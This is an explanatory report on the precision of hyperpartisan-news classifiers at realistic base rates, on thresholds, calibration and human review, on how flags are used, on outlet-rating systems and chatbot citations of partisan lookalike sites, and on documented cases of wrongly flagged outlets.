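The winner of the 2019 shared task had a precision of 0.871 on the hidden test articles, so about seven of every eight flags were right. Half of the test articles were hyperpartisan. If only one article in 20 were hyperpartisan, nearly three of every four flags from a classifier with the same error rates would be wrong.

### From a balanced test to a news stream

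Precision depends on how common hyperpartisan articles are. In principle, recall and the false positive rate don't, because recall is calculated only from hyperpartisan articles and the false positive rate only from the others.

Kiesel and colleagues report a recall of 0.755 for the winner, and 12.9% of its flags were wrong. On a balanced test, this implies a false positive rate of 0.755 × 0.129 / 0.871, or 11.2%. (The difference from the 11.1% given earlier is rounding.)

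If p is the base rate, the share of all screened articles that really are hyperpartisan, then:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

The top line is the share of all articles that the program flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share that it flags at all. For 100,000 articles, the results are:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Hyperpartisan articles missed | Precision |
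|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37,750 | 5,590 | 12,250 | 87% |
| 20% | 15,100 | 8,950 | 4,900 | 63% |
| 5% | 3,775 | 10,620 | 1,225 | 26% |
| 1% | 755 | 11,070 | 245 | 6% |

The program performs equally well in every row, but a lower base rate leaves more ordinary articles for it to flag wrongly. A flag multiplies the odds that an article is hyperpartisan by 0.755 / 0.112, or about 6.7. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 6.7 to 19, a probability of only 26%. Half of the flags are right when the base rate is about 13%.

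Accuracy would not show how many flags are wrong. If 5% of articles were hyperpartisan, the winning classifier's accuracy would be 88%, higher than the 82% with which it won the contest, but a classifier that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate.

A program with the same recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.44% to reach 90% precision at a 5% base rate. That is one twenty-fifth of the winner's rate, and would mean roughly 420 wrong flags instead of 10,620. The 2019 test was too small to confirm such a low rate. A program with no wrong flags on the 314 ordinary articles could still have a true rate of nearly 1%, and it would take about 680 ordinary articles without a wrong flag to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.44%.

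Choosing a different entry from the contest wouldn't help much. At a 5% base rate, 28% of the flags from Borat Sagdiyev, the entry with the highest precision, would be correct. For Brenda Starr, which found 97% of the hyperpartisan articles, the figure would be 6%, compared with 5% for flagging articles at random.

### How common hyperpartisan news is

The closest measures of the base rate come from studies that count visits, shares or reactions by outlet instead of classifying individual articles. Most of these studies use a broader or different category than hyperpartisan news.

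Studies that track people's browsing find that hyperpartisan sites receive a small share of news visits. Froio and Brehm (2021), in *Digital Media and Populism*, summarise one from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which participants visited the legacy press 19 times as often as hyperpartisan news. Hyperpartisan sites would account for 5% of visits if these were the only two kinds of news site, but the real share is lower because people also visit broadcasters, tabloids and other sites.

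de León, Makhortykh and Adam (2024), in *Hyperpartisan, Alternative, and Conspiracy Media Users*, tracked 1,093 people in Germany and Switzerland during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. They recorded 1,052 visits to pages about the virus on hyperpartisan, alternative and conspiracy sites, and 59,063 on mainstream sites, so the three categories together had 1.7% of the visits.

Figures from social media are mostly higher. Altay, Kleis Nielsen and Fletcher (2022), in *Quantifying the “infodemic”*, found that untrustworthy outlets had 2.3% of web traffic in 2020 but 14.0% of Facebook engagement. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Junk news dominating coverage of US midterms on social media* (2018) put "junk news" at about 25% of the election content people shared. Junk news means sources that publish misleading or false information, typically in a hyperpartisan, extreme or conspiratorial way. The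 Institute's *Junk news ‘not prevalent’ on Twitter, but more likely to be shared* (2019) found that, before the 2019 European elections, junk news made up less than 4% of the news sources shared on Twitter, but 21% of those shared in Polish.

If each of these figures were the base rate, the 2019 winner's precision would vary enormously:

| What the study counted | Share | Precision at that base rate |
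|---|---|---|
| Visits to pages about COVID-19, Germany and Switzerland | 1.7% | 11% |
| Web traffic to news outlets, 2020 | 2.3% | 14% |
| News sources shared on Twitter, European elections | Under 4% | Under 22% |
| Visits to hyperpartisan sites and the legacy press, six countries | 5% | 26% |
| Facebook engagement with news outlets, 2020 | 14% | 52% |
| Content shared before the US midterms | 25% | 69% |

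Much of this range comes from differences in the unit counted. A platform that screens each article once needs the share of articles that are hyperpartisan. To know how often readers will see a wrong flag, it needs the share of views, which a few viral stories can make very different. But part of the gap between browsing and social media is real. Among visits whose entry point de León and colleagues could identify, 48% of those to hyperpartisan, alternative and conspiracy pages began on social media, compared with only 13% of those to mainstream pages. If those proportions held for all visits, the three categories would make up about 6% of visits that began on social media and less than 1% of direct visits.

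The share of people who visit hyperpartisan sites can't be used as the base rate in the formula. *Drifting Away from the Mainstream* reports that 11.19% of participants in Spain and 6.83% in the United States visited a hyperpartisan site at least once, yet Froio and Brehm found that such sites had their largest share of visits in the United States. Shares of browsing sessions have the same problem. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that left-leaning accounts came across low-quality sites in 29% of sessions on the chronological feed and 6% on the algorithmic one. If each session contains 20 links and 1% of all links lead to such sites, about 18% of sessions will include at least one. The comparison between feeds still suggests that changing how a platform ranks posts can change the base rate severalfold.

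The number of wrong flags also depends on which articles are screened. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure* reports that misinformation made up about 20% of TikTok posts, weighted by views, in a study of six platforms. The figure is probably stable, since Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes consistent results from October 2025. But it doesn't apply to everything on TikTok, because the study covered only topics such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine.

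A platform can raise precision by screening only political articles. In the web-tracking data from *Post Post-Broadcast Democracy?*, by Stier, Mangold and colleagues, American participants averaged 125 website visits a day, of which 1.5 were to news and 0.24 to political news. Suppose that 2% of news visits were to hyperpartisan articles, all of them political. Those articles would then account for about 13% of political news visits, and the winner's precision would rise from 12% to 49%. The true gain may be smaller, because a classifier probably flags fewer than 11% of non-political articles such as football reports.

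All these counts by outlet also miss hyperpartisan articles in ordinary outlets. Stier and colleagues classified only online-only sites as hyperpartisan, which ruled out a television channel's website, however one-sided it was. The two invented publishers from the discussion of labels illustrate the possible effect. If 60% of articles on hyperpartisan sites and 3% of those elsewhere were hyperpartisan, and hyperpartisan sites published 2% of all articles, the base rate would be about 4%, and most of the hyperpartisan articles would come from ordinary outlets.

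The share of articles a classifier flags is not a reliable measure of the base rate, because some flags are wrong. The 2019 winner would flag 11% of a stream that contained no hyperpartisan articles. The correction is to subtract the false positive rate from the share flagged, then divide the result by recall minus the false positive rate. Lyu and colleagues trained a model that flagged about 15% of 1.8 million headlines. If it had the winner's error rates, the true share would be only about 6%, though its error rates probably differ because it classifies headlines.

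A base rate of around 5% is a reasonable starting assumption for general political news. Browsing data would support a lower rate, and 20% seems plausible mainly for links shared during a heated election campaign. Once a platform has labelled a random sample, it should use its own figure instead.

### What a higher threshold costs

The threshold is the easiest thing to change. Kiesel and colleagues published one precision and one recall for each program without the scores behind them, so the rows below for thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 are invented. They show what might happen to the same classifier at a 5% base rate if the published results came from a threshold of 0.5.

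| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.5% | 11.2% | 3,775 | 10,620 | 1,225 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 3% | 2,750 | 2,850 | 2,250 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0.5% | 1,500 | 475 | 3,500 | 76% |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | – |

The best row in the table depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed article and a wrong flag are equally bad, a threshold of 0.95 is best, with 3,975 mistakes. A threshold of 0.5 produces 11,845 mistakes, more than twice as many as flagging nothing. If missing a hyperpartisan article is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, 0.5 is best. If a wrong flag is five times as bad as a miss, the platform is better off not using this classifier.

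These weights depend on what a flag triggers, so nobody can derive them from the data alone. A wrong flag that only puts an article in a queue for staff does far less harm than one that cuts off its advertising. A platform that uses the same flags for several purposes should therefore set several thresholds.

The precision of a given threshold also changes with the base rate. In the invented example, flags above 0.95 would be right 94% of the time at a base rate of 20%, but only 38% of the time at 1%. If a platform chose its threshold during an election campaign, its flags could become much less reliable afterwards, when hyperpartisan articles may be rarer.

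### What calibration adds

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the articles it scores at 0.8 are hyperpartisan. To check this, an evaluator sorts labelled articles into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its share of hyperpartisan articles. If the two differ, the evaluator can fit a simple curve that converts scores into probabilities, and test the curve on other labelled articles.

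With calibrated scores, the platform can calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of error does. It should flag an article when the probability that it is hyperpartisan exceeds W / (W + M), where W is the harm from a wrong flag and M is the harm from a missed article. If a wrong flag is nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 0.9.

Calibration on a balanced test set doesn't carry over to a stream with a different base rate. On balanced data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an article is hyperpartisan. If only 5% of the stream is hyperpartisan, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same article fall to 9 to 19. That is a probability of 32%, not the 90% a platform might take the score to mean. For a true probability of 90%, the article would need a score of about 0.994 from the same classifier.

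Calibration does not make the classifier better at telling the two kinds of article apart. The converted scores normally rank articles in the same order as before, so raising precision still means losing some recall.

### Wrong flags at a single outlet

A newspaper that publishes 100 ordinary articles a day would get about 11 wrong flags a day, or 335 in a 30-day month. If a platform penalised any outlet that collected ten flags in a month, the penalty would depend mostly on how much an outlet publishes. The newspaper would typically reach the limit on the first day, while a site that published 12 articles a month, all hyperpartisan, would average nine flags and usually avoid the penalty.

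The share of articles flagged is a fairer measure. About 11% of the newspaper's articles would be flagged, compared with 76% of the partisan site's. But the platform has to compare an outlet's share with the classifier's false positive rate, not with zero, because a newspaper with no hyperpartisan articles would still have about a tenth of its output flagged.

Even this assumes that all ordinary outlets have the same false positive rate. If ten newspapers each publish 100 ordinary articles a day, they will get about 112 wrong flags between them, but eight of the papers might get 5 each and the other two 36 each. A classifier makes the same mistake whenever the same cue appears, so a newspaper with a combative house style, a daily column or frequent use of words like "slams" will get wrong flags day after day, and these errors won't average out as it publishes more.

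Errors cluster by topic for a similar reason. Reports on abortion or immigration quote angry people and use words that also appear in hyperpartisan articles, so an outlet that specialises in these subjects will probably get more wrong flags than one that covers transport. In an example from a different task, Stier, Froio and Ho (2023, *Mainstreaming the populist radical right?*) trained a language model to sort news articles by topic and checked 250 of its decisions by hand. It was right about 77% of the time overall, but its accuracy on immigration ranged from 60% in Spain to 96% in the United Kingdom. These country figures are rough, because the check covered an average of only 25 articles per country and topic. The model had also learned to associate immigration with foreign food and travel, and it labelled an article about the price of eating out in Rome as immigration news.

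A platform should read a random sample of an outlet's flagged articles before acting against the whole outlet. If 30 of 40 sampled flags are wrong, more flags of the same kind do not add evidence that the outlet is hyperpartisan.

### Human review and an "unsure" class

Human reviewers can remove many of the wrong flags. At a 5% base rate and the original threshold, they would read about 14,400 of every 100,000 articles. At the $3 per judgment that Bhuiyan and colleagues paid, reading each one once would cost about $43,000. The classifier would still save a lot of work, because the reviewers would see 75.5% of the hyperpartisan articles while reading only 14% of all articles.

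Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose each confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. About 3,400 correct and 1,060 wrong flags would remain, for a precision of 76%. If the platform required a second reviewer to agree, precision would rise to about 97% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. It would actually rise less, because two people tend to misjudge the same articles, and reviewers who know that the program has flagged an article may be more inclined to confirm the flag.

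An "unsure" class makes the work more manageable. The platform sets two thresholds, flags articles above the upper one, passes those below the lower one, and labels the rest "unsure". In the invented example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95 would flag 1,975 articles, of which 76% were hyperpartisan, and label another 12,420 "unsure", of which 18% were hyperpartisan. Reviewers could start with the unsure articles that are spreading fastest, and the platform could leave the others alone. If the platform quietly demoted the unsure articles instead, it would in effect be flagging them, and 82% of those flags would be wrong.

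The "undecided" class also suits the subject, since people can't agree about some articles either. But it makes published scores easier to inflate, because a program can achieve almost any precision by labelling the hard articles undecided. Researchers who use such a class should therefore report how many articles fall into it and how many of those are hyperpartisan.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

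The formula assumes that the classifier's recall and false positive rate will be the same in use as they were in the test, but they will probably differ. The test left out disputed articles, which are probably harder to classify. But it also contained only political news, so the false positive rate may be lower on a stream full of sport and weather. The two effects could partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

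The winner's false positive rate is also uncertain because of chance, with an interval of 8% to 15%. At a 5% base rate, that uncertainty alone means precision could be anywhere from 21% to 33%.

A platform can avoid most of these assumptions by running the classifier without acting on its flags and having people label 300 flagged articles chosen at random. If 26% of them are hyperpartisan, the true precision is probably within five points of that. Recall is much harder to measure. At a 5% base rate, only about 1.4% of the articles the classifier does not flag are hyperpartisan, so people would have to read 1,000 of them to find about 14.

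## Deciding what happens to a flagged article

A precision of 26% would be good enough for some uses of a flag and far too low for others, depending on how much harm a wrong flag does, who suffers it and whether anyone can undo it.

### From research to removal

The table lists seven uses, starting with the mildest. The precision figures are judgments rather than research findings, and someone who worries more about missed articles could defend lower ones.

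| Use of a flag | What a wrong flag costs | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A small error in an estimate | Any, if the error rates are known |
| Queue for human reviewers | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | About 20% |
| Suggesting other coverage | Some unnecessary links | About 50% |
| Tag for readers | A false public statement about an article | 95% |
| Lower ranking | Readers, often without the publisher knowing why | 95%, with human checks |
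| Loss of advertising | Income from a page or a whole site | 99%, with human checks |
| Removal | The article's entire audience | None is high enough |

Researchers who count flags across millions of articles can correct the total for the classifier's known error rates. The correction fails if they compare left-wing and right-wing news and the classifier makes more mistakes on one side, because the additional mistakes will look like more hyperpartisanship on that side.

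A review queue saves money even when most flags are wrong. With the costs and error rates used earlier, finding each hyperpartisan article would cost about $12, compared with $60 if reviewers read articles at random. The publisher loses nothing as long as the flagged article keeps its normal place in the feed while it waits for review.

Linking to other coverage is gentler than tagging an article because it doesn't accuse the publisher of anything. A news app could put such links under every political article and do without a classifier. The app should pick the links itself, because telling readers to search for themselves could backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who search for more about a false article may come to believe it more.

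When a platform tags an article as hyperpartisan, it makes a public claim about someone's work, and at 26% precision most of those claims would be false. Missing a hyperpartisan article also does more harm with tags than with a review queue, because readers may assume that an untagged article is balanced.

Lowering an article's ranking is less visible than tagging it, so mistakes are harder to catch. The publisher sees fewer visitors but can't tell whether the platform, the headline or the subject was responsible. Correcting the error a week later does little good because hardly anyone reads week-old news.

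Advertising has a different problem because the advertiser sets the threshold but the publisher bears the loss from wrong flags. An advertiser that avoids a wrongly flagged page can place the same advertisement on thousands of others, so it has a strong incentive to choose a low threshold. The publisher loses the income from that page, or from all its pages if the advertiser drops the whole site.

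Removing a flagged article is hard to justify, however precise the classifier is, because a hyperpartisan article can be accurate and lawful. Even if 99% precision were enough to justify removal, existing test sets are far too small to confirm that a classifier reaches it when 5% of articles are hyperpartisan.

### What is really in use

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, no major platform runs a classifier that flags hyperpartisan articles. The systems that come closest do something else:

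| System | Who or what decides | What it rates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Journalists | Outlets | Reliability |
| AllSides | Editors and reader surveys | Mainly outlets | Left to right |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Editors | Outlets | Left to right, and factual accuracy |
| Ad Fontes Media | Panels of analysts | Articles, averaged into outlet scores | Left to right, and reliability |
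| AllSides's bias checker | A program | Articles | Left to right |
| *Los Angeles Times* Insights | A program | Opinion and similar articles | Left to right |
| Meta's political content systems | A program | Posts | Whether a post is political |

NewsGuard's ratings are the easiest to mistake for ratings of hyperpartisanship. Its journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and a site needs 60 to count as reliable. The criteria include correcting errors, avoiding deceptive headlines, disclosing who owns the site and handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly. None of them covers whether a site presents opposing views, so a site that names its owners and corrects its mistakes could presumably score well without ever quoting an opponent. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) lists Fox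 News and CNN among the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, and the left-wing Daily Kos and right-wing Gateway Pundit among those it rated unreliable.

The *Los Angeles Times* system rates single articles automatically. In March 2025 the newspaper began attaching computer-generated notes to opinion columns and other pieces that take a position. Each note placed the piece on a scale from left to right and set out opposing views, and no journalist reviewed it before publication. Almost immediately, the newspaper had to remove a note from a column about the Ku Klux Klan in Anaheim because critics said it played down the Klan's racism. Adding opposing views to every article requires a judgement about which views are worth including, a problem that annotators also face. The notes also measure slant, and they appear mostly on openly opinionated pieces, which the usual definition of hyperpartisan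 news excludes.

For several years, Meta used even broader systems to identify political posts of all kinds and recommend fewer of them. In January 2025, it announced that it would reverse this policy. Such systems treat both versions of the bus-fare story alike because both are about politics.

Research prototypes come closer to showing readers a text classifier's output. *NewsUnfold Tests a Crowdsourced Approach to Detecting Media Bias*, by Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues, describes a website on which a classifier highlights sentences that may be biased. Readers can agree or disagree with each highlight and explain why. Once a sentence has at least five votes, the researchers turn them into a new label and use it to retrain the classifier. Highlighting sentences seems fairer than tagging a whole article, because the publisher and the reader can both see which sentences the classifier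 flagged. But the site had only 12 articles, and highlights can't mark facts an article leaves out.

### Whether tags change what people read or believe

The best evidence on tags comes from the randomised trial by Aslett and colleagues. In May and June 2020 they offered a random group of American adults an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. The shield was green for reliable sites, red for unreliable ones, gold for satire and grey for sites where users supply the content. Clicking on it showed the reasons for the rating.

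The trial ran for three to four weeks. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people at the end and had browsing records for 968. They found no measurable change in how much news people read from reliable or unreliable sites, and every estimated effect on reading was below 0.08 standard deviations. They also found no measurable change in trust in the media, hostility between the parties' supporters, political cynicism, or belief in six false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

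These null results are more informative than most because the trial was large enough to detect small average effects, of about 0.09 standard deviations for reading and 0.065 for attitudes. The researchers also ran two checks on whether people had installed the extension. They report that 80% of the treatment group passed both, but elsewhere they report that 57% of those who completed the second survey had installed it. If the lower figure is right, the average effect on people who used the extension could be somewhat larger than the average across the whole group.

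Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% hadn't visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, and the average score of the news people read was already 87.6. Many may also have seen few shields, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The tags may have helped the people who started with the least reliable news. Among this tenth of participants, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% during the trial and was 8.6% higher in the two weeks afterwards, when the free version of the extension had stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had gradually learned which sites to avoid. That is possible, but luck may also have played a part. The group contained only about 97 people, split between treatment and control, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. It is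 also a little suspicious that the effect was larger after the tags disappeared.

Aslett and colleagues tested tags for reliability, and a tag for slant might work differently. Timo Spinde and four co-authors tested one in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022). They gave 985 people a biased liberal or conservative article, with or without a general warning about media bias, highlights on biased passages, and a tag showing the article's political position. The warning and the highlights made people more aware of the bias, but the tag did not. None of the three changed people's attitudes to the article's subject.

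Tags that dispute a specific claim have done better. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* cites several experiments in which warning people that fact-checkers had contested a post made them substantially less willing to share it. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 people misinformation on X with a correction from either experts or other users, and both kinds of correction reduced confidence in the false claim. The study is small, and every participant saw a correction, so some of the drop could have come from asking people the same question twice.

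A hyperpartisan tag is more like a slant tag than a correction, because it describes an article's manner without marking anything in it as wrong. No trial up to 2026 seems to have tested tags from a hyperpartisan news classifier during people's ordinary reading. Wrong tags are harder to justify if the benefit is small, and existing evidence suggests that tags would have little effect on the average reader and possibly some effect on the small group who read the most partisan news.

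### Ratings inside chatbots

Chatbots have given outlet ratings a new use, because they cite websites when they answer questions about the news. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its extension now works inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The extension shows a score next to each source the chatbot cites, such as 15 out of 100 for the Russian state news agency TASS. OpenAI and Google did not build this into their products, and only people who pay $4.95 a month for the extension see the scores. The people who most need a warning about their sources probably will not subscribe.

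In September, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* that suggested why people might want such ratings. They tested seven chatbots with questions about the coming US elections, using prompts that involved 12 partisan sites made to look like local news, six on the left and six on the right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. With 24 answers from each chatbot, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

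| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

The ranking means little with so few answers. The 95% interval is roughly 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok, and the results don't reliably distinguish the chatbots in between. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts linked this gap to the progressive networks publishing much more often. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

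NewsGuard sells a product that addresses the problem it measured, so independent evidence is important. NPR provided some a month later. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported that ChatGPT included such sites in its answers about key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. A security firm had traced 37 sites in the same group, and NPR couldn't find out who ran them.

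The two tests gave different results for Google. In NewsGuard's audit, Gemini cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers. The tests used different questions and checked for different sites, which may be enough to explain the difference.

Neither test shows how often chatbots cite partisan sites in ordinary use. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from conversations on a platform where people compare AI search systems. About 9% of the citations were to news sources. These news citations leaned clearly towards liberal outlets, but few were to low-credibility sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a test conducted with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though a search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first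 page offered false information. Chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

These findings are compatible. On a well-covered subject, a chatbot can cite many established outlets, but in a House race that few newspapers cover, a site with 16 articles about one candidate may be the most detailed source available. NewsGuard also tends to choose difficult questions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its chatbot audits deliberately use leading prompts, and repeating an audit weeks later is likely to produce different answers.

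A hyperpartisan article classifier would probably not have caught the Kalamazoo Beacon, because a calm, accurate report on a candidate's housing plan contains no insults and is not odd on its own. The problem shows only when someone looks at all 16 articles together or finds out who paid for them. In Alaska's Senate race, local reporters traced one lookalike site to American Independent Media and another to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. Telling readers who owns a site requires no judgment about tone or balance, and a legitimate publisher has little reason to object to it. A chatbot could also name the owner when it is known.

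Outlet ratings can also have harsher effects in a chatbot than in a browser. NewsGuard's own chatbot answers only from sources that the company rates as generally reliable. NewsGuard says that 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated qualify. An outlet with a score of 55 gets a warning beside its links in the browser extension, but it doesn't appear in the chatbot. Outlets have disputed ratings that only led to warnings, and they have more reason to dispute ratings that exclude them.

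### Asking readers instead of analysing the text

The simplest way to identify untrustworthy outlets without using the text of their articles is to ask ordinary people which outlets they trust. Pennycook and Rand, in *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality*, had 1,010 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 60 sources: mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published fabricated stories. When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings counted equally, every mainstream outlet except Salon scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake-news site.

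This is a clean separation for such a cheap method, but much of it came from raters who had never heard of the sites. Without their ratings, six mainstream outlets, including the Guardian, Fox News and Politico, scored below the most trusted fake site. Pennycook and Rand conclude that people distrust what they don't recognise, and that platforms should therefore include ratings from people unfamiliar with a source. That works on average, but it would count against a new or small outlet, however good its reporting. It may also fail against sites that imitate familiar names. The most trusted fake site was news4ktla.com, whose address resembles that of KTLA, a Los Angeles television station.

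Eight professional fact-checkers also rated the sources, and their ratings agreed closely with the public's. Nieman Lab attributes this largely to both groups giving hyperpartisan and fake sites very low marks. The two groups agreed much less about which mainstream outlets were better than others. The public's ratings might therefore be good enough to push the worst sites down a feed, but not to rank ordinary newspapers.

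Another method is to treat the political diversity of an outlet's audience as a sign of its quality, as Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*. They used browsing records from 6,890 Americans who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, and NewsGuard's reliability scores for 3,765 sources. They measured diversity as the variance of the readers' positions on the scale. An outlet with four readers at 1, 1, 2 and 2 has a variance of 0.25, and one with readers at 1, 3, 5 and 7 has a variance of 5.

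Popularity had almost no correlation with reliability (0.03), while diversity had a moderate one (0.38, after the researchers accounted for the audience's average position). They then added diversity to a standard recommendation program, which suggests sites that people with similar browsing habits visit. The new version suggested more reliable sites, especially to people who read the most misinformation, and was only slightly worse at predicting what people would visit. The test used only sites that each person had already visited, so it doesn't show how people would respond to unfamiliar recommendations.

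A correlation of 0.38 means diversity accounts for about 14% of the remaining variation in reliability scores, far too little to judge any single outlet. A careful newspaper in a town where nearly everyone votes the same way would score badly. The relationship was nearly five times as strong for sites with mostly Republican audiences as for those with mostly Democratic ones. When the researchers weighted readers by how often they visited, the relationship almost vanished for the latter. A platform that relied on diversity would therefore be better at finding unreliable sites on the right than on the left.

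Both methods rate outlets, so neither can find the three hyperpartisan articles among a hundred from one newspaper. Asking readers to rate individual posts would avoid this problem, and *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* presents such ratings as a way to act before fact-checkers finish. But organised partisans could use them to bury accurate reporting they dislike. Audience diversity is harder to manipulate, provided the platform can detect fake accounts. Like lay trust ratings, it seems best suited to small adjustments in ranking, where no single signal decides how many people see an article.

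## When a legitimate outlet is wrongly flagged

An outlet that is wrongly flagged can lose readers, advertising and reputation. Suppose a newspaper gets 40% of its visits through a platform that halves the reach of flagged articles. If the classifier wrongly flags 11% of its articles, and those articles are of average popularity, the newspaper loses about 2% of its visits. If the platform instead halves the reach of everything the newspaper publishes, the loss is 20%.

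Even the smaller loss matters if it falls mainly on one subject. A classifier repeats its mistakes on similar articles, so most of the wrong flags might be on the newspaper's immigration coverage. An editor who sees that these reports reach few people has a financial reason to commission fewer of them, or to cut the angry quotations that made the story worth reporting. People outside the newsroom would not know that a classifier had influenced the coverage.

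A public tag also harms an outlet's reputation, since rivals can quote it long after the platform has withdrawn it. It may drive away few readers, because NewsGuard's ratings barely changed what the average participant read in the randomised trial, but advertisers and chatbot companies that use the same ratings could do more damage. A wrong tag also hurts the organisation that applied it, because readers who know the newspaper is fair will probably pay less attention to the next tag, even if that one is right.

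Missed articles do harm as well. Readers of the hyperpartisan bus-fare story don't learn why the council raised the fare, and the council members are left to endure the insults. Legitimate outlets lose readers and advertising to competitors whose invective costs less to produce than reporting. This harm is easy to overlook because it is spread across many people, and no one is notified when a classifier misses an article. A platform that responds only to complaints will hear mostly from flagged publishers and may raise its threshold for flagging until the classifier catches almost nothing.

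Still, a missed article leaves everyone as they would be without the classifier, while a wrong flag harms a legitimate publisher. This is a good reason to weight wrong flags more heavily than misses when a flag leads to a tag or a penalty, but not when it only adds the article to a review queue.

### Four documented mistakes

No documented case of a wrongly flagged outlet seems to involve a hyperpartisan news classifier, which is unsurprising because no major platform is known to use one. The closest cases concern propaganda, reliability, state control and political advertising. A largely automated system made the disputed decisions about political advertising, and people made them in the other cases.

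In November 2016 *The Washington Post* reported on an anonymous group, PropOrNot, that had listed more than 200 websites as routine outlets for Russian propaganda. The list included Russian state media but also independent American sites such as Truthdig and the finance blog Naked Capitalism, which demanded a retraction. About two weeks later the *Post* said in an editor's note that it did not vouch for the group's findings about any individual outlet, and that PropOrNot had since removed some sites. The group's criteria did not require a site to know that it was echoing Russian propaganda, so a sincere critic of American foreign policy could be listed. Because the group was anonymous, the listed sites could not find out who had judged them.

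In January 2019, Microsoft's Edge browser for phones warned people who had switched on NewsGuard's ratings that Mail Online, the *Daily Mail*'s website, generally failed to maintain basic standards of accuracy and accountability. NewsGuard changed the rating from red to green that month after speaking to the publisher. Steven Brill, one of NewsGuard's founders, accepted that the publisher was right in some important respects. NewsGuard's journalists had made the original judgment, and they corrected it only after the warning had made headlines. A small site with the same complaint would have had less influence. The reversal doesn't show which rating was right, since many people still consider Mail Online unreliable.

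On April 4, 2023, Twitter, under Elon Musk, tagged the main account of NPR, the American public radio network, as "US state-affiliated media", the same category as Russia's RT. The company made this decision without a classifier. Its published policy had named NPR as an example of an outlet that the tag did not cover, because NPR had editorial independence. NPR said that less than 1% of its annual budget came directly from the federal government. Twitter changed the tag to "government-funded media" within days, NPR stopped posting, and Twitter dropped such tags later that month. Months later, Nieman Reports put the fall in NPR's web traffic at only about one percentage point, since Twitter had never supplied much of it. Leaving would have been harder for an outlet that got half its readers from Twitter.

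**Facebook's political advertisements.** The best measurements of automated errors come from Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*. Facebook requires advertisers to declare advertisements about elections, politics and social issues. It looks for undeclared ones mainly with software, helped by reports from users and some human reviewers, and takes down those it finds. The researchers collected 33.8 million advertisements from 215,030 advertisers between July 2020 and February 2021. Three of them then read a random sample of 300 that Facebook had taken down in the United States for being political and undeclared:

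| Researchers' verdict | Advertisements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 65 | 22% |
| Not political | 166 | 55% |
| Could not agree | 69 | 23% |

The audit reports a precision of 45% if every disputed advertisement is counted as a correct decision. If none is, precision is 22%. Of the 166 advertisements that were clearly misclassified, 73 were for commercial products or services and 24 concerned COVID-19. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an advertisement from a Ford dealership in Las Vegas and another that promoted a local news item about 11 new COVID-19 cases.

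Facebook made even more errors by missing political advertisements than by wrongly flagging other ones. It missed an estimated 116,963 in the period and caught about 32,000, a recall of 22%. The researchers estimate that it missed under 1% of political advertisements in the United States but up to 45% in some other countries.

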